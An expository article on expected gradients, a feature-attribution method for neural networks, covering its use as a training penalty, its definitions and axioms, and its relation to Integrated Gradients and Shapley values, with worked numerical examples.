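# Expected gradients and the training of neural networks with attribution penalties

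## Feature attributions and penalties on them

Expected gradients is a method for explaining a neural network's predictions that can also help train one. For each prediction, it assigns every input feature (a pixel, a laboratory value, the activity of a gene) a number for how much that feature contributed. Many methods do this, but Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, designed theirs so that the numbers can be differentiated and estimated with little computation. A developer can therefore train the network with a condition on these numbers, such as that a certain feature should get no credit or that neighbouring pixels should get similar credit. They call such a condition an attribution prior, though "attribution penalty" is a plainer name.

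### Input gradients and attributions

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the input features, and returns one or more outputs, such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. The outputs also depend on the weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. To explain a prediction, one holds the weights fixed and asks how the features affected one output. There can be many features. The running example in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) is an image network that takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and scores it against 1,000 kinds of object.

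A linear model's output is easy to attribute to its features, because each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. If f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (1, 4), the output is 11, of which x₁ contributed 3 and x₂ contributed 8. A deep network has no such coefficients. The closest substitute is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, evaluated at the given input. It gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and standard software computes it for all features in one backward pass through the network. In the linear example, the input gradient is (3, 2), which are the coefficients.

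A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output, like the 3 and the 8 above. This differs from an input gradient, which measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The coefficients of a linear model provide both kinds of information, but in a neural network the two can differ completely.

### Saturation and the reference input

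Researchers use the term saturation for the problem that a function can have a flat region where the input gradient is near zero although the feature matters. For example, let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and is flat afterwards, and let the input be x = 2. The input gradient there is zero, since a small change to x doesn't change the output. Yet moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the whole increase is due to x because it is the only feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function as its example because a very small network can compute it, with a single ReLU unit (a common building block that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero).

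The large trained network in the 2016 paper was routinely in flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues took a photograph that it labelled as a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938, and marked the pixels with the largest gradients. Most lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network's high score had not depended on them. They then took thirty randomly chosen images, dimmed each one to black, and followed the score of its top class as they restored the brightness. Every curve flattened out, most of them by a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores flattened as well, so the cause was not the network's last step, which squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1. They hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and fade once the network has learned those features well, when the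 input lies far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches. If they are right, saturation results from successful training, and a better network will not prevent it.

The remedy is to compare the prediction for the input with the prediction for a reference input, which most papers call the baseline, instead of measuring the effect of a small change. Sundararajan and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper that people already assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The reference represents that absence, and is usually a black image for photographs and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. In the example, with the reference x = 0, the feature receives the whole difference, f(2) − f(0) = 1. With several features, a rule has to divide the difference among them. Integrated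 Gradients, the method of the 2017 paper, does this by accumulating input gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input, so it counts the steep stretch as well as the flat one.

Attributions depend on the reference, and an unsuitable one makes them unhelpful. If the reference is a black image, black pixels receive zero attribution, even where their blackness matters. Erion and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, where the empty middle of a 0 helps to distinguish it from other digits. Expected gradients instead averages Integrated Gradients over many references drawn from the data.

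### Penalties in the training loss

Training chooses the weights by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. Many settings of the weights usually do about equally well, and developers often add a regularisation term to the loss that favours some of these settings over others. The classic example is weight decay, which adds up the squares of the weights and so favours small ones. A factor λ, the penalty weight, sets how strongly the term counts. The term has no effect when λ is zero, while very large values make the network less accurate in favour of a smaller penalty.

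Weights are an awkward place to express a preference about features, however. Even the simple wish that the output should not react sharply to its inputs does not translate cleanly. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, observe that small weights guarantee small derivatives only when the model is simple enough; in a nonlinear network large weights do not always go with large derivatives. An attribution penalty states the preference in terms of the features directly:

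total loss = task loss + λ · Ω(attributions)

Here Ω is any differentiable function that turns the attributions into one number for training to keep small.

Researchers want such a term because models can reach right answers from wrong evidence. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a case in which a system trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. Using the rule to decide who needs a hospital bed would have been dangerous. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, give an example from comment moderation. Their classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, against 0.085 for "I am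 straight", and Integrated Gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

That attribution exposed the fault but did not fix it. Collecting more data might fix it, but is expensive. Deleting the suspect feature is easy but crude, since an annotator who marks a feature as irrelevant may be wrong about some examples, so *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) keeps the feature and applies a soft penalty to its use. The central idea of this line of work is that if an attribution reveals that a model uses the wrong evidence, penalising that attribution during training might change what evidence the model uses. The paper attaches an important condition, which is that the explanation must describe the model's behaviour faithfully.

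A toy case shows how an attribution penalty can work. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1 in every training example, and the correct answer has the same value. Then f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 all fit perfectly and have the same task loss. Suppose also that x₁ is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the attribution to x₁ is 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and ½ in the third. A penalty of λ times the square of that attribution adds λ, 0 and λ/4 to their losses, so for any positive λ the model that uses only x₂ has the lowest total loss. If x₁ predicted the training labels better than x₂ did, λ would have to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the worse fit of the model that uses only x₂.

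The size of the penalty weight depends on the scale of Ω, so values from different papers are not comparable. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, and Liu and Avci settled on a million for removing bias. In *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) reported training a network for handwritten digits with a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

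The same toy case shows how a penalty on input gradients can fail. A function of x₁ alone that stays at 0 until x₁ passes ¼, rises to 1 by the time x₁ reaches ¾, and stays there also fits the training data perfectly. Its input gradient is zero at 0 and 1, the only values in the data, so the penalty is zero even though the output depends only on the shortcut. The attribution to x₁ at the input (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), is still 1, so a penalty on that attribution would be nonzero. Erion and colleagues argue more generally that methods limited to input gradients change the decision boundary locally but often leave the underlying decision-making unchanged. Ross and colleagues had acknowledged that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the boundary, but held that they are still the right quantity for constraining the boundary itself. The toy function proves only that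 the failure is possible, and experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks behave like it.

### From double backpropagation to expected gradients

Penalties on derivatives are older than most of the literature on attribution. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in the input to have little effect on the output, so they added a term to the loss that grows with the network's input derivatives. Flake and Pearlmutter give this term as the squared length of the gradient of the error, rather than of the output, with respect to the input. The method is called double backpropagation because it requires differentiating a loss that already contains a derivative. The penalty treated all features alike. In 2017 Ross and colleagues restricted it to features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant for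 the example at hand, and Erion and colleagues count this as the first attribution prior. In June 2019 Liu and Avci moved from input gradients to Integrated Gradients, penalising the squared distance between a word's attribution and a target value, which was zero for words that name an identity group. Later that month Erion and colleagues posted the first preprint on expected gradients. Its penalties apply to relations between attributions (similar credit for neighbouring pixels or for related genes) and need no target for any single feature. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

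*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) builds on *Right for the Right Reasons* by requiring that the gradients on irrelevant features be small and stay small when those features change slightly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply a squared attribution penalty to concepts that they locate inside a network, and have done so in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on, which the earlier papers mostly left implicit. Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when someone changes a feature or concept. On their account, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, so long as its score would be the same if the gender were different.

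The attribution computed for a feature can fall without the model relying any less on that feature. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses the same kind of objective, task loss plus λ times a penalty that pulls attributions towards human guidance. It cautions that a good match between attributions and guidance does not establish what the model causally relies on.

Several kinds of evidence about expected gradients answer different questions. Proofs establish mathematical properties of the attributions, such as that they add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the references. Benchmarks on trained models test whether removing the features with the largest attributions changes the output most. Training experiments compare networks trained with and without a penalty on accuracy, on robustness to noise, or on whether the network drops a shortcut that the experimenters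 planted. Tests of reliance change the feature itself and measure the effect on the output, which is the most direct check on the condition that Ross and colleagues set. Measurements of time and memory show whether the penalty is practical, since every attribution adds gradient computations to each training step.

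## The definition of expected gradients and what is proved about it

Expected gradients (EG) averages Integrated Gradients (IG) over many references, so its formula and most proofs about it start from IG with a single reference.

### Integrated Gradients from a single reference

Let f be the output under study, x the input to explain and x′ the reference. Every point on the straight line between them has the form x′ + α(x − x′), where α = 0 gives the reference and α = 1 gives the input. With ∂ᵢf(z) standing for the derivative of f with respect to feature i at the point z, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution to feature i as

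IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the total change in feature i. Multiplying the two gives a change in output, so attributions have the same units as the output. The factor comes from the chain rule, because feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ as α goes from 0 to 1.

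For f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) with reference (0, 0), the line from the reference to the input consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α between 0 and 1. The slope in x₁ equals x₂, which is 3α on the line and averages 1.5. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope in x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the difference between f(2, 3) and f(0, 0).

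Now let the reference be (2, 1), where the output is 2. On this line x₁ stays at 2, so its attribution is zero. x₂ rises from 1 to 3 while the slope stays at 2, so its attribution is 4. IG gives (3, 3) from the first reference and (0, 4) from the second. Each pair of attributions adds up to the change in output from its own reference, but the second gives x₁ no credit even though the output is proportional to x₁.

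### The black-pixel problem

The zero in the second result appears because x₁ has the same value in the input and the reference, which makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero whatever f is. For the same reason, black pixels get no credit when the reference image is black. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions a picture of a blackbird, where the black pixels presumably matter most. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the attributions of an accurate image network skip the black parts of the animal. Changing the reference colour moves the problem to pixels of the new colour, so a white reference gives white pixels no credit.

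An all-zero reference can be defended for images if black stands for "nothing here", because a black pixel is then a missing feature and should get no credit. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a value of zero carries information. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts patients' risk from measurements that include blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so the model would rightly predict a high risk for a patient with that level, but IG with an all-zero reference would attribute none of the risk to blood sugar.

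Sturmfels and colleagues consider several other references for images. One sets each pixel to the extreme value farthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its reference value, but the resulting image contains a great deal of information about the original and hardly represents its absence. A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing information, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. An image of random noise has neither fault, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance, and those get no credit. The natural remedy is to average the results over many noise images. The references in such an average need not be noise.

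### Three forms of expected gradients

Erion and colleagues average over references from the data. Let D be the reference distribution, in their case the distribution of the training data, and let E stand for an average over random draws. The first form of the definition is

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ ~ D of [ IGᵢ(x, x′) ]

If D has a density p_D, which says how likely each reference is, the average becomes an integral, and inserting the formula for IG gives a double integral:

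EGᵢ(x) = ∫ ( (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα ) p_D(x′) dx′

The inner integral is also an average, over a position α that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on α, so it can move inside, and the two averages merge:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ ~ D and α ~ U(0, 1) of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

U(0, 1) is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The third form is the useful one for training because it leaves no integral to compute. Each sampled term uses one random reference and one random position, and requires one gradient evaluation. The average of many terms approaches the exact value, but the average of only a few may be far from it.

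In the example, suppose the references (0, 0) and (2, 1) are equally likely. EG is then the average of (3, 3) and (0, 4), which is (1.5, 3.5). The third form gives the same result. For x₁, the term in brackets is 2 · 3α with the first reference, which averages 3 over α, and always 0 with the second. For x₂, it is 3 · 2α with the first, which also averages 3, and always 4 with the second.

EG generally differs from IG measured from the average reference, although the two agree for linear models. Here the average reference is (1, 0.5), and IG from that point gives (1.75, 3.75). A developer therefore cannot generally save work by averaging the references first.

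### Completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by axioms, which are properties they think any good attribution method should have. They first looked for an experimental test, but every one they could think of left it unclear whether a strange result came from the attribution method, the model, or the way the test altered the data. Erion and colleagues state that EG inherits the axioms because it also integrates along straight lines, which is nearly right. Lundstrom and colleagues checked the properties one by one for methods that use a distribution of references, and found that some carry over unchanged while others must be restated.

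Completeness needs a new statement because there is no longer one reference output to subtract. For EG it is

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

so the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the references. To prove it, follow the output along the line from one reference and call it g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf, and these are exactly the terms that IG integrates. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Mathematicians call this the gradient theorem. Averaging both sides over the references completes the proof. In the example, the attributions sum to 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. The outputs at the two references are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1, and 6 − 1 is also 5.

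Erion and colleagues write at one point that EG attributions sum to the model's output. This is shorthand for the full statement in their methods section, and it is exact only when the model's mean output over the references is zero.

Completeness also provides a check on numerical accuracy. Software approximates IG's integral with a sum over points on the line, usually 20 to 300, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add up the attributions and use more points if the total doesn't match the difference in outputs. The same check works for EG, although Sturmfels and colleagues found that EG needs more samples to pass it. But completeness determines only the total. A method that gave all 5 units to x₁ and none to x₂ would also satisfy it, so the division among features needs another justification.

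### Unused features and features at their mean

If f does not depend on feature i, then EGᵢ(x) = 0 for every input x, because ∂ᵢf is zero everywhere and so is every term in the average. Economists call such a feature a dummy. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property sensitivity (b), and Erion and colleagues call it sensitivity, which can be confused with a different axiom of that name.

The converse is false, as a linear model shows. Let f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i over the references. The slope in feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so

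EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature at its reference mean gets an attribution of zero, however large its coefficient. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (1, 4), with reference means of 1 and 2, EG is (0, 4). Yet raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 3, more than the same change in x₂ would.

So in a linear model, averaging over references moves the blind spot from the value of the reference to the mean of the data. This is often an improvement. A black pixel in a bird photograph gets credit if the same pixel is bright in other photographs, and so does a fatal blood sugar level, because it is far from the mean. But a patient with average blood sugar gets zero for it even if the model uses blood sugar. The zero means only that this value moves the prediction neither up nor down compared with other patients. Zeros on many inputs with different blood sugar values are much stronger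 evidence that the model does not use it, since in a linear model only wᵢ = 0 can produce them all.

In a nonlinear model the positive and negative terms may cancel at some other value, or at none. Whatever the model, a feature's attribution is zero if the feature has the same value in the input and in every reference. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are black in practically every image, so EG gives them almost no attribution, even if a bright corner would strongly change the network's output.

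### Linearity and invariance

Suppose a model is a weighted sum of two others, af + bg. Its attributions are then the same weighted sum of theirs:

EGᵢ(x; af + bg) = a · EGᵢ(x; f) + b · EGᵢ(x; g)

EG is linear in the model because derivatives and averages are both linear, provided that the reference distribution stays the same. For example, adding 10x₁ to x₁x₂ adds 10 · (2 − 1) = 10 to the attribution of x₁ and doesn't change that of x₂, so EG becomes (11.5, 3.5). Linearity is convenient for ensembles that combine the outputs of several networks with fixed weights. It doesn't extend to nonlinear steps, such as converting a classifier's raw scores to probabilities. Attributions for the scores and the probabilities can therefore rank features differently, and a paper should state which of the two it explains.

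Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and training may end at any of them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that, without it, attributions could carry information about the architecture. IG and EG satisfy the axiom because derivatives depend only on the function. Some older methods violate it, including DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with finite differences inside the network and passes them back layer by layer.

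An exception occurs at kinks, the points where a ReLU network changes slope and has no derivative. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂. If the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), the whole line between them lies on the kink, so the IG formula has no defined value. Software still returns a value, usually by treating the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. Two networks that compute the same maximum can then get different attributions. A network that computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gets (0, 1), while one that computes it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gets (1, 0).

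Sundararajan and colleagues try to exclude this problem by assuming that f is differentiable almost everywhere, but the example meets that condition and still fails. IG requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the line, as Lundstrom and colleagues state. They also show that attributions can jump near a kink. For f = |x₁ − x₂| with the reference (0, 0) and x₁ fixed at 1, moving x₂ from just above 1 to just below it changes the attribution to x₁ from −1 to 1. Averaging over references helps in both cases. If the references have a continuous density, a line that stays on a kink has probability zero, and jumps of this kind average out. However, real training sets are finite, and with yes-or-no features a line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is not rare.

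Lundstrom and colleagues prove two further properties of EG. First, changing a feature's units does not change its attribution if one also converts the model and the references. Moving from Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, shrinks the difference between input and reference and steepens the slope by the same factor. Second, if f never decreases as features move from any reference towards the input, no attribution is negative, because the slope and the difference never have opposite signs. They introduced the second property for single-reference methods, to repair a theorem about which methods satisfy the other axioms.

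### Sensitivity to a single changed feature

Sensitivity (a) requires that when an input and a reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Input gradients fail this requirement in flat regions. IG satisfies it because the features that don't change between the reference and the input get zero attribution, so by completeness the changed feature gets the whole difference in output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness alone would not guarantee sensitivity (a), since a different method could give attribution to unchanged features.

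For EG the condition is stricter. Suppose that every reference agrees with the input in all features except i. Then

EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

which is nonzero exactly when the output differs from the mean reference output. It is not enough that the output differs from each reference output separately. Let f(x) = x, let the input be 1, and let 0 and 2 be equally likely references. IG gives 1 from the first reference and −1 from the second, and EG gives zero. This is again the feature at its mean. The axiom also has little to say about ordinary data, because a random training example almost never matches the input in every feature but one.

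### Symmetry

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in x₁ + x₂ or x₁x₂. Erion and colleagues write that symmetric features with identical values should get identical attributions, and that EG satisfies this because IG does. As worded, the claim is false. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0.5) as the only reference, EG equals IG and the attributions are 1 and 0.5. The original axiom for IG excludes this case by also requiring the two features to have equal values in the reference.

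For a distribution, the corresponding condition is that the features be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their values in every reference leaves the distribution unchanged. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that EGᵢ(x) = EGⱼ(x) if f is symmetric in features i and j, xᵢ = xⱼ, and the two features are exchangeable in the references. Each reference can be paired with its mirror image, in which the two values are swapped. The swap changes neither f nor x, so feature i's attribution from a reference equals feature j's attribution from the mirror image. The two references are equally likely, so the average attributions are equal. In the example, if (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) each have probability ½, both features get 0.75.

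Exchangeability requires more than the two features having the same range or the same mean. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)x₃ at (1, 1, 1), and let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability in the references. Suppose x₁ always equals x₃, while x₂ is independent of both. Then x₁ and x₂ have the same marginal distribution and play identical roles in f, but EG attributes ¼ to x₁ and ⅜ to x₂. The attribution to x₁ is smaller because x₁ changes along the path only when x₃ also starts from 0, which lowers the average slope of f with respect to x₁.

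Features of real data are rarely exchangeable, so the symmetry axiom rarely applies to EG with data references, but this does not seem to be a defect.

 In the first example, x₂ started at 0.5 and had less far to go than x₁, so a smaller share is reasonable.

All these proofs concern the exact average. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) lists six axioms for EG and states that the estimate from a single random reference satisfies only one of them, the dummy property. Its exclusion of linearity and implementation invariance assumes fresh random draws for each model. Both properties hold even for one sample if the models share the same reference and α. Completeness, sensitivity (a) and symmetry fail either way.

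### What the reference distribution decides

Erion and colleagues present EG as a way to avoid an arbitrary choice of reference. Sturmfels and two colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the EG paper, ask whether it only postpones the problem, since one now has to choose a distribution. The running example suggests that the choice still matters a great deal. For the same model and input, the attributions are (3, 3) with all the probability on (0, 0), (2.25, 3.25) with three quarters of it there and the rest on (2, 1), and (0, 4) with all of it on (2, 1).

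The argument for drawing baselines from the training data is that it gives "missing" a definite meaning. Someone who does not know a patient's blood sugar would assume that it is somewhere in the range found among patients, not that it is zero. The data distribution expresses that assumption, and the training set supplies samples from that distribution. The attributions then explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction, as completeness requires.

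That is one comparison among several. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists candidates for forecasting models: the average weather for the day of the year, an earlier forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts. According to the paper, an advantage of using an explicit reference is that it makes clear which question is being asked. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, uses counterfactuals as references. These are altered versions of the same input, produced by a generative model. The paper extends this approach to EG by averaging over a distribution of counterfactuals, so that each case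 is compared with variants of itself instead of with the population.

Other researchers look for neutrality in the model's output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, hold that a neutral reference must lie on the decision boundary, where the network prefers no class, and search for a boundary point for each input. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, aim for a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The average prediction over a dataset is usually not neutral in this sense. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of a disease and the average prediction in the data is 5%. EG attributions sum to plus 25 percentage points and explain why the risk is above average. Attributions measured from a reference on the boundary, at 50%, sum to minus 20 points and explain why the model does not diagnose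 the disease. Both explanations are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will get the sign of the total wrong.

Some reference distributions are poor choices for any question. Sturmfels and colleagues consider references made by adding random noise to the input, which makes EG similar to SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The mean of these references is the input, so every feature is at its mean and the exact attributions for a linear model are all zero.

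### Inputs on the path that resemble no real data

Drawing references from the data ensures that both ends of each line are realistic, but the points between them may not be. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between a smoker and a non-smoker is a patient with a value of 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures generally lie outside the training distribution. EG may even be worse in this respect than IG with a black reference, whose path consists of dimmed copies of one photograph.

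In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) describe harder cases from the forecasting of bank losses. Two versions of a loan portfolio may contain different loans, and some inputs are discrete management decisions, so a point between two forecasts may be meaningless. Martino and Tschiatschek add that a straight line can cross regions where artefacts dominate the gradients, which is one reason they use a curved path instead. Checking completeness cannot reveal these problems, because the attributions sum to the correct total however the network behaves along the path.

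Two models that agree on all the data can have very different attributions. Suppose that two features are always both 0 or both 1 in the data. The models x₁x₂ and x₁² then agree on every example and at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, the attributions at (1, 1) are (½, ½) for the first model and (1, 0) for the second. The derivatives differ because they measure the effect of changing one feature without the other, which never happens in the data.

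## How expected gradients relates to Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, is a way to divide credit among people who produce something together. Many attribution methods apply it to the features of a model. Expected gradients is based on a later variant for continuous quantities, so it equals the ordinary Shapley value for some models but not for others.

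### The Shapley value and the meaning of an absent feature

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every group of players. Suppose that one musician earns 10 alone, another earns 20 alone, and together they earn 60. If the first musician starts and the second joins, they contribute 10 and 50. In the opposite order, they contribute 40 and 20. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all orders, here 25 for the first musician and 35 for the second. For n players, the formula is

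φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes a group's worth by joining it gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each game.

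To apply the rule to a model, one can treat the features as players and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are present. A network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so one must choose values to replace them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares three ways to do this.

Baseline Shapley sets absent features to their values in one reference x′:

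v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

Random Baseline Shapley draws the reference from a distribution D and averages the output:

v(S) = E over x′ ~ D of [ f(x_S, x′_rest) ]

The conditional rule also averages, but only over data that agree with the input on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), Baseline Shapley with the reference (0, 0) gives (3, 3). Neither feature raises the output while the other is zero, so whichever is changed second contributes all 6. With the reference (2, 1), the result is (0, 4). If both references are equally likely, Random Baseline Shapley gives (1.5, 3.5). IG and EG give the same values for this example.

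Random Baseline Shapley and the conditional rule differ when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and the person is very tall. When only height is present, Random Baseline Shapley combines this person's height with the weights of people of all heights. The conditional rule uses only the weights of people who are equally tall. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules coincide if the features are independent.

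Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not help to choose among these rules, because it applies only once v is fixed. It also describes properties of v rather than of the model, so a feature that the model ignores may still receive a nonzero share if it changes v.

### From single switches to a straight line

In Baseline Shapley, each feature jumps from its reference value to its input value in one step, while IG moves all features together along a straight line. The Aumann-Shapley value links the two methods. Robert Aumann and Shapley developed it for games with a continuum of tiny players and published it in 1974, and IG applies it to a model.

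Sundararajan and Najmi note that, for smooth functions, Baseline Shapley approaches integrated gradients (IG) as the change in each feature is divided into more equal steps. Each of a feature's m steps is treated as a separate player, and the feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' shares. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, a random order of the steps moves all features forward at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input.

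The function x₁x₂², with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), shows the transition in numbers. Each step of x₁ adds 1/m times the current value of x₂². In a random order, x₂ is equally likely to have completed 0, 1, 2, … or m of its own steps at that moment, so the average of x₂² is

1/3 + 1/(6m)

This is also the total attribution to x₁. It is 1/2 for m = 1, 5/12 for m = 2 and 0.35 for m = 10, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows. The rest goes to x₂. Baseline Shapley (m = 1) therefore gives (1/2, 1/2), and IG (the limit) gives (1/3, 2/3).

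Averaging over references turns Baseline Shapley into Random Baseline Shapley and IG into EG. EG is therefore the Aumann-Shapley counterpart of Random Baseline Shapley, not of the conditional rule.

### When the two families agree

The two families agree for multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable separately, such as x₁x₂ or 3x₁x₂x₃ − x₂. A proof starts by letting each feature switch from its reference value to its input value at its own random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All switching orders are then equally likely, so the average effect of feature i's switch is its Baseline Shapley attribution.

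Suppose that feature i switches at time t. Because f is linear in xᵢ, the switch changes the output by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf, where ∂ᵢf depends only on the other features. Each of those has already switched with probability t, so its average value is x′ⱼ + t(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), which is its value at position t on the straight line. For a multilinear function of independent quantities, the average output equals the output at the average inputs. The average effect of a switch at time t is therefore

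(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x′ + t(x − x′))

Averaging over t gives the formula for integrated gradients (IG). This is a diagonal formula because the straight line is the diagonal of the box with the reference and the input at opposite corners. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, trace the idea to Guillermo Owen, who showed in 1972 how to extend any game to a multilinear function whose Aumann-Shapley value is the game's Shapley value.

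The proof also shows why the result fails for x₁x₂². When x₁ switches at time t, x₂ is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, so the average of x₂² is t. On the straight line, x₂ equals t, so its square is t². Averaged over t from 0 to 1, t is 1/2 and t² is 1/3.

Adding any function of a single variable, such as x₂², preserves the agreement, since both methods assign its whole change to that variable. Sun and Sundararajan prove that if the two methods agree for every reference and input, the function must be a multilinear function plus functions of single variables. The methods can still agree on other functions for particular references. For example, both split the change in x₁²x₂² equally between the two variables when the reference is (0, 0).

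Sun and Sundararajan wanted to explain changes in business figures, many of which are calculated by multiplying other figures together. In one of their examples, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point gives contributions that add up to 130.5, more than the actual increase of 86. The formula that both methods produce attributes about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

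Expected gradients therefore gives a multilinear model the same attributions as Random Baseline Shapley, whatever the reference distribution. This includes linear models, where both methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Neural networks are usually not multilinear, so the two methods generally differ on them, by an amount that depends on the network.

### Where they differ

In all four examples below, the reference is (0, 0). The last two functions come from Sundararajan and Najmi.

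| Function | Input | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| x₁x₂² | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (5, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | (170, 46) | (180, 36) |

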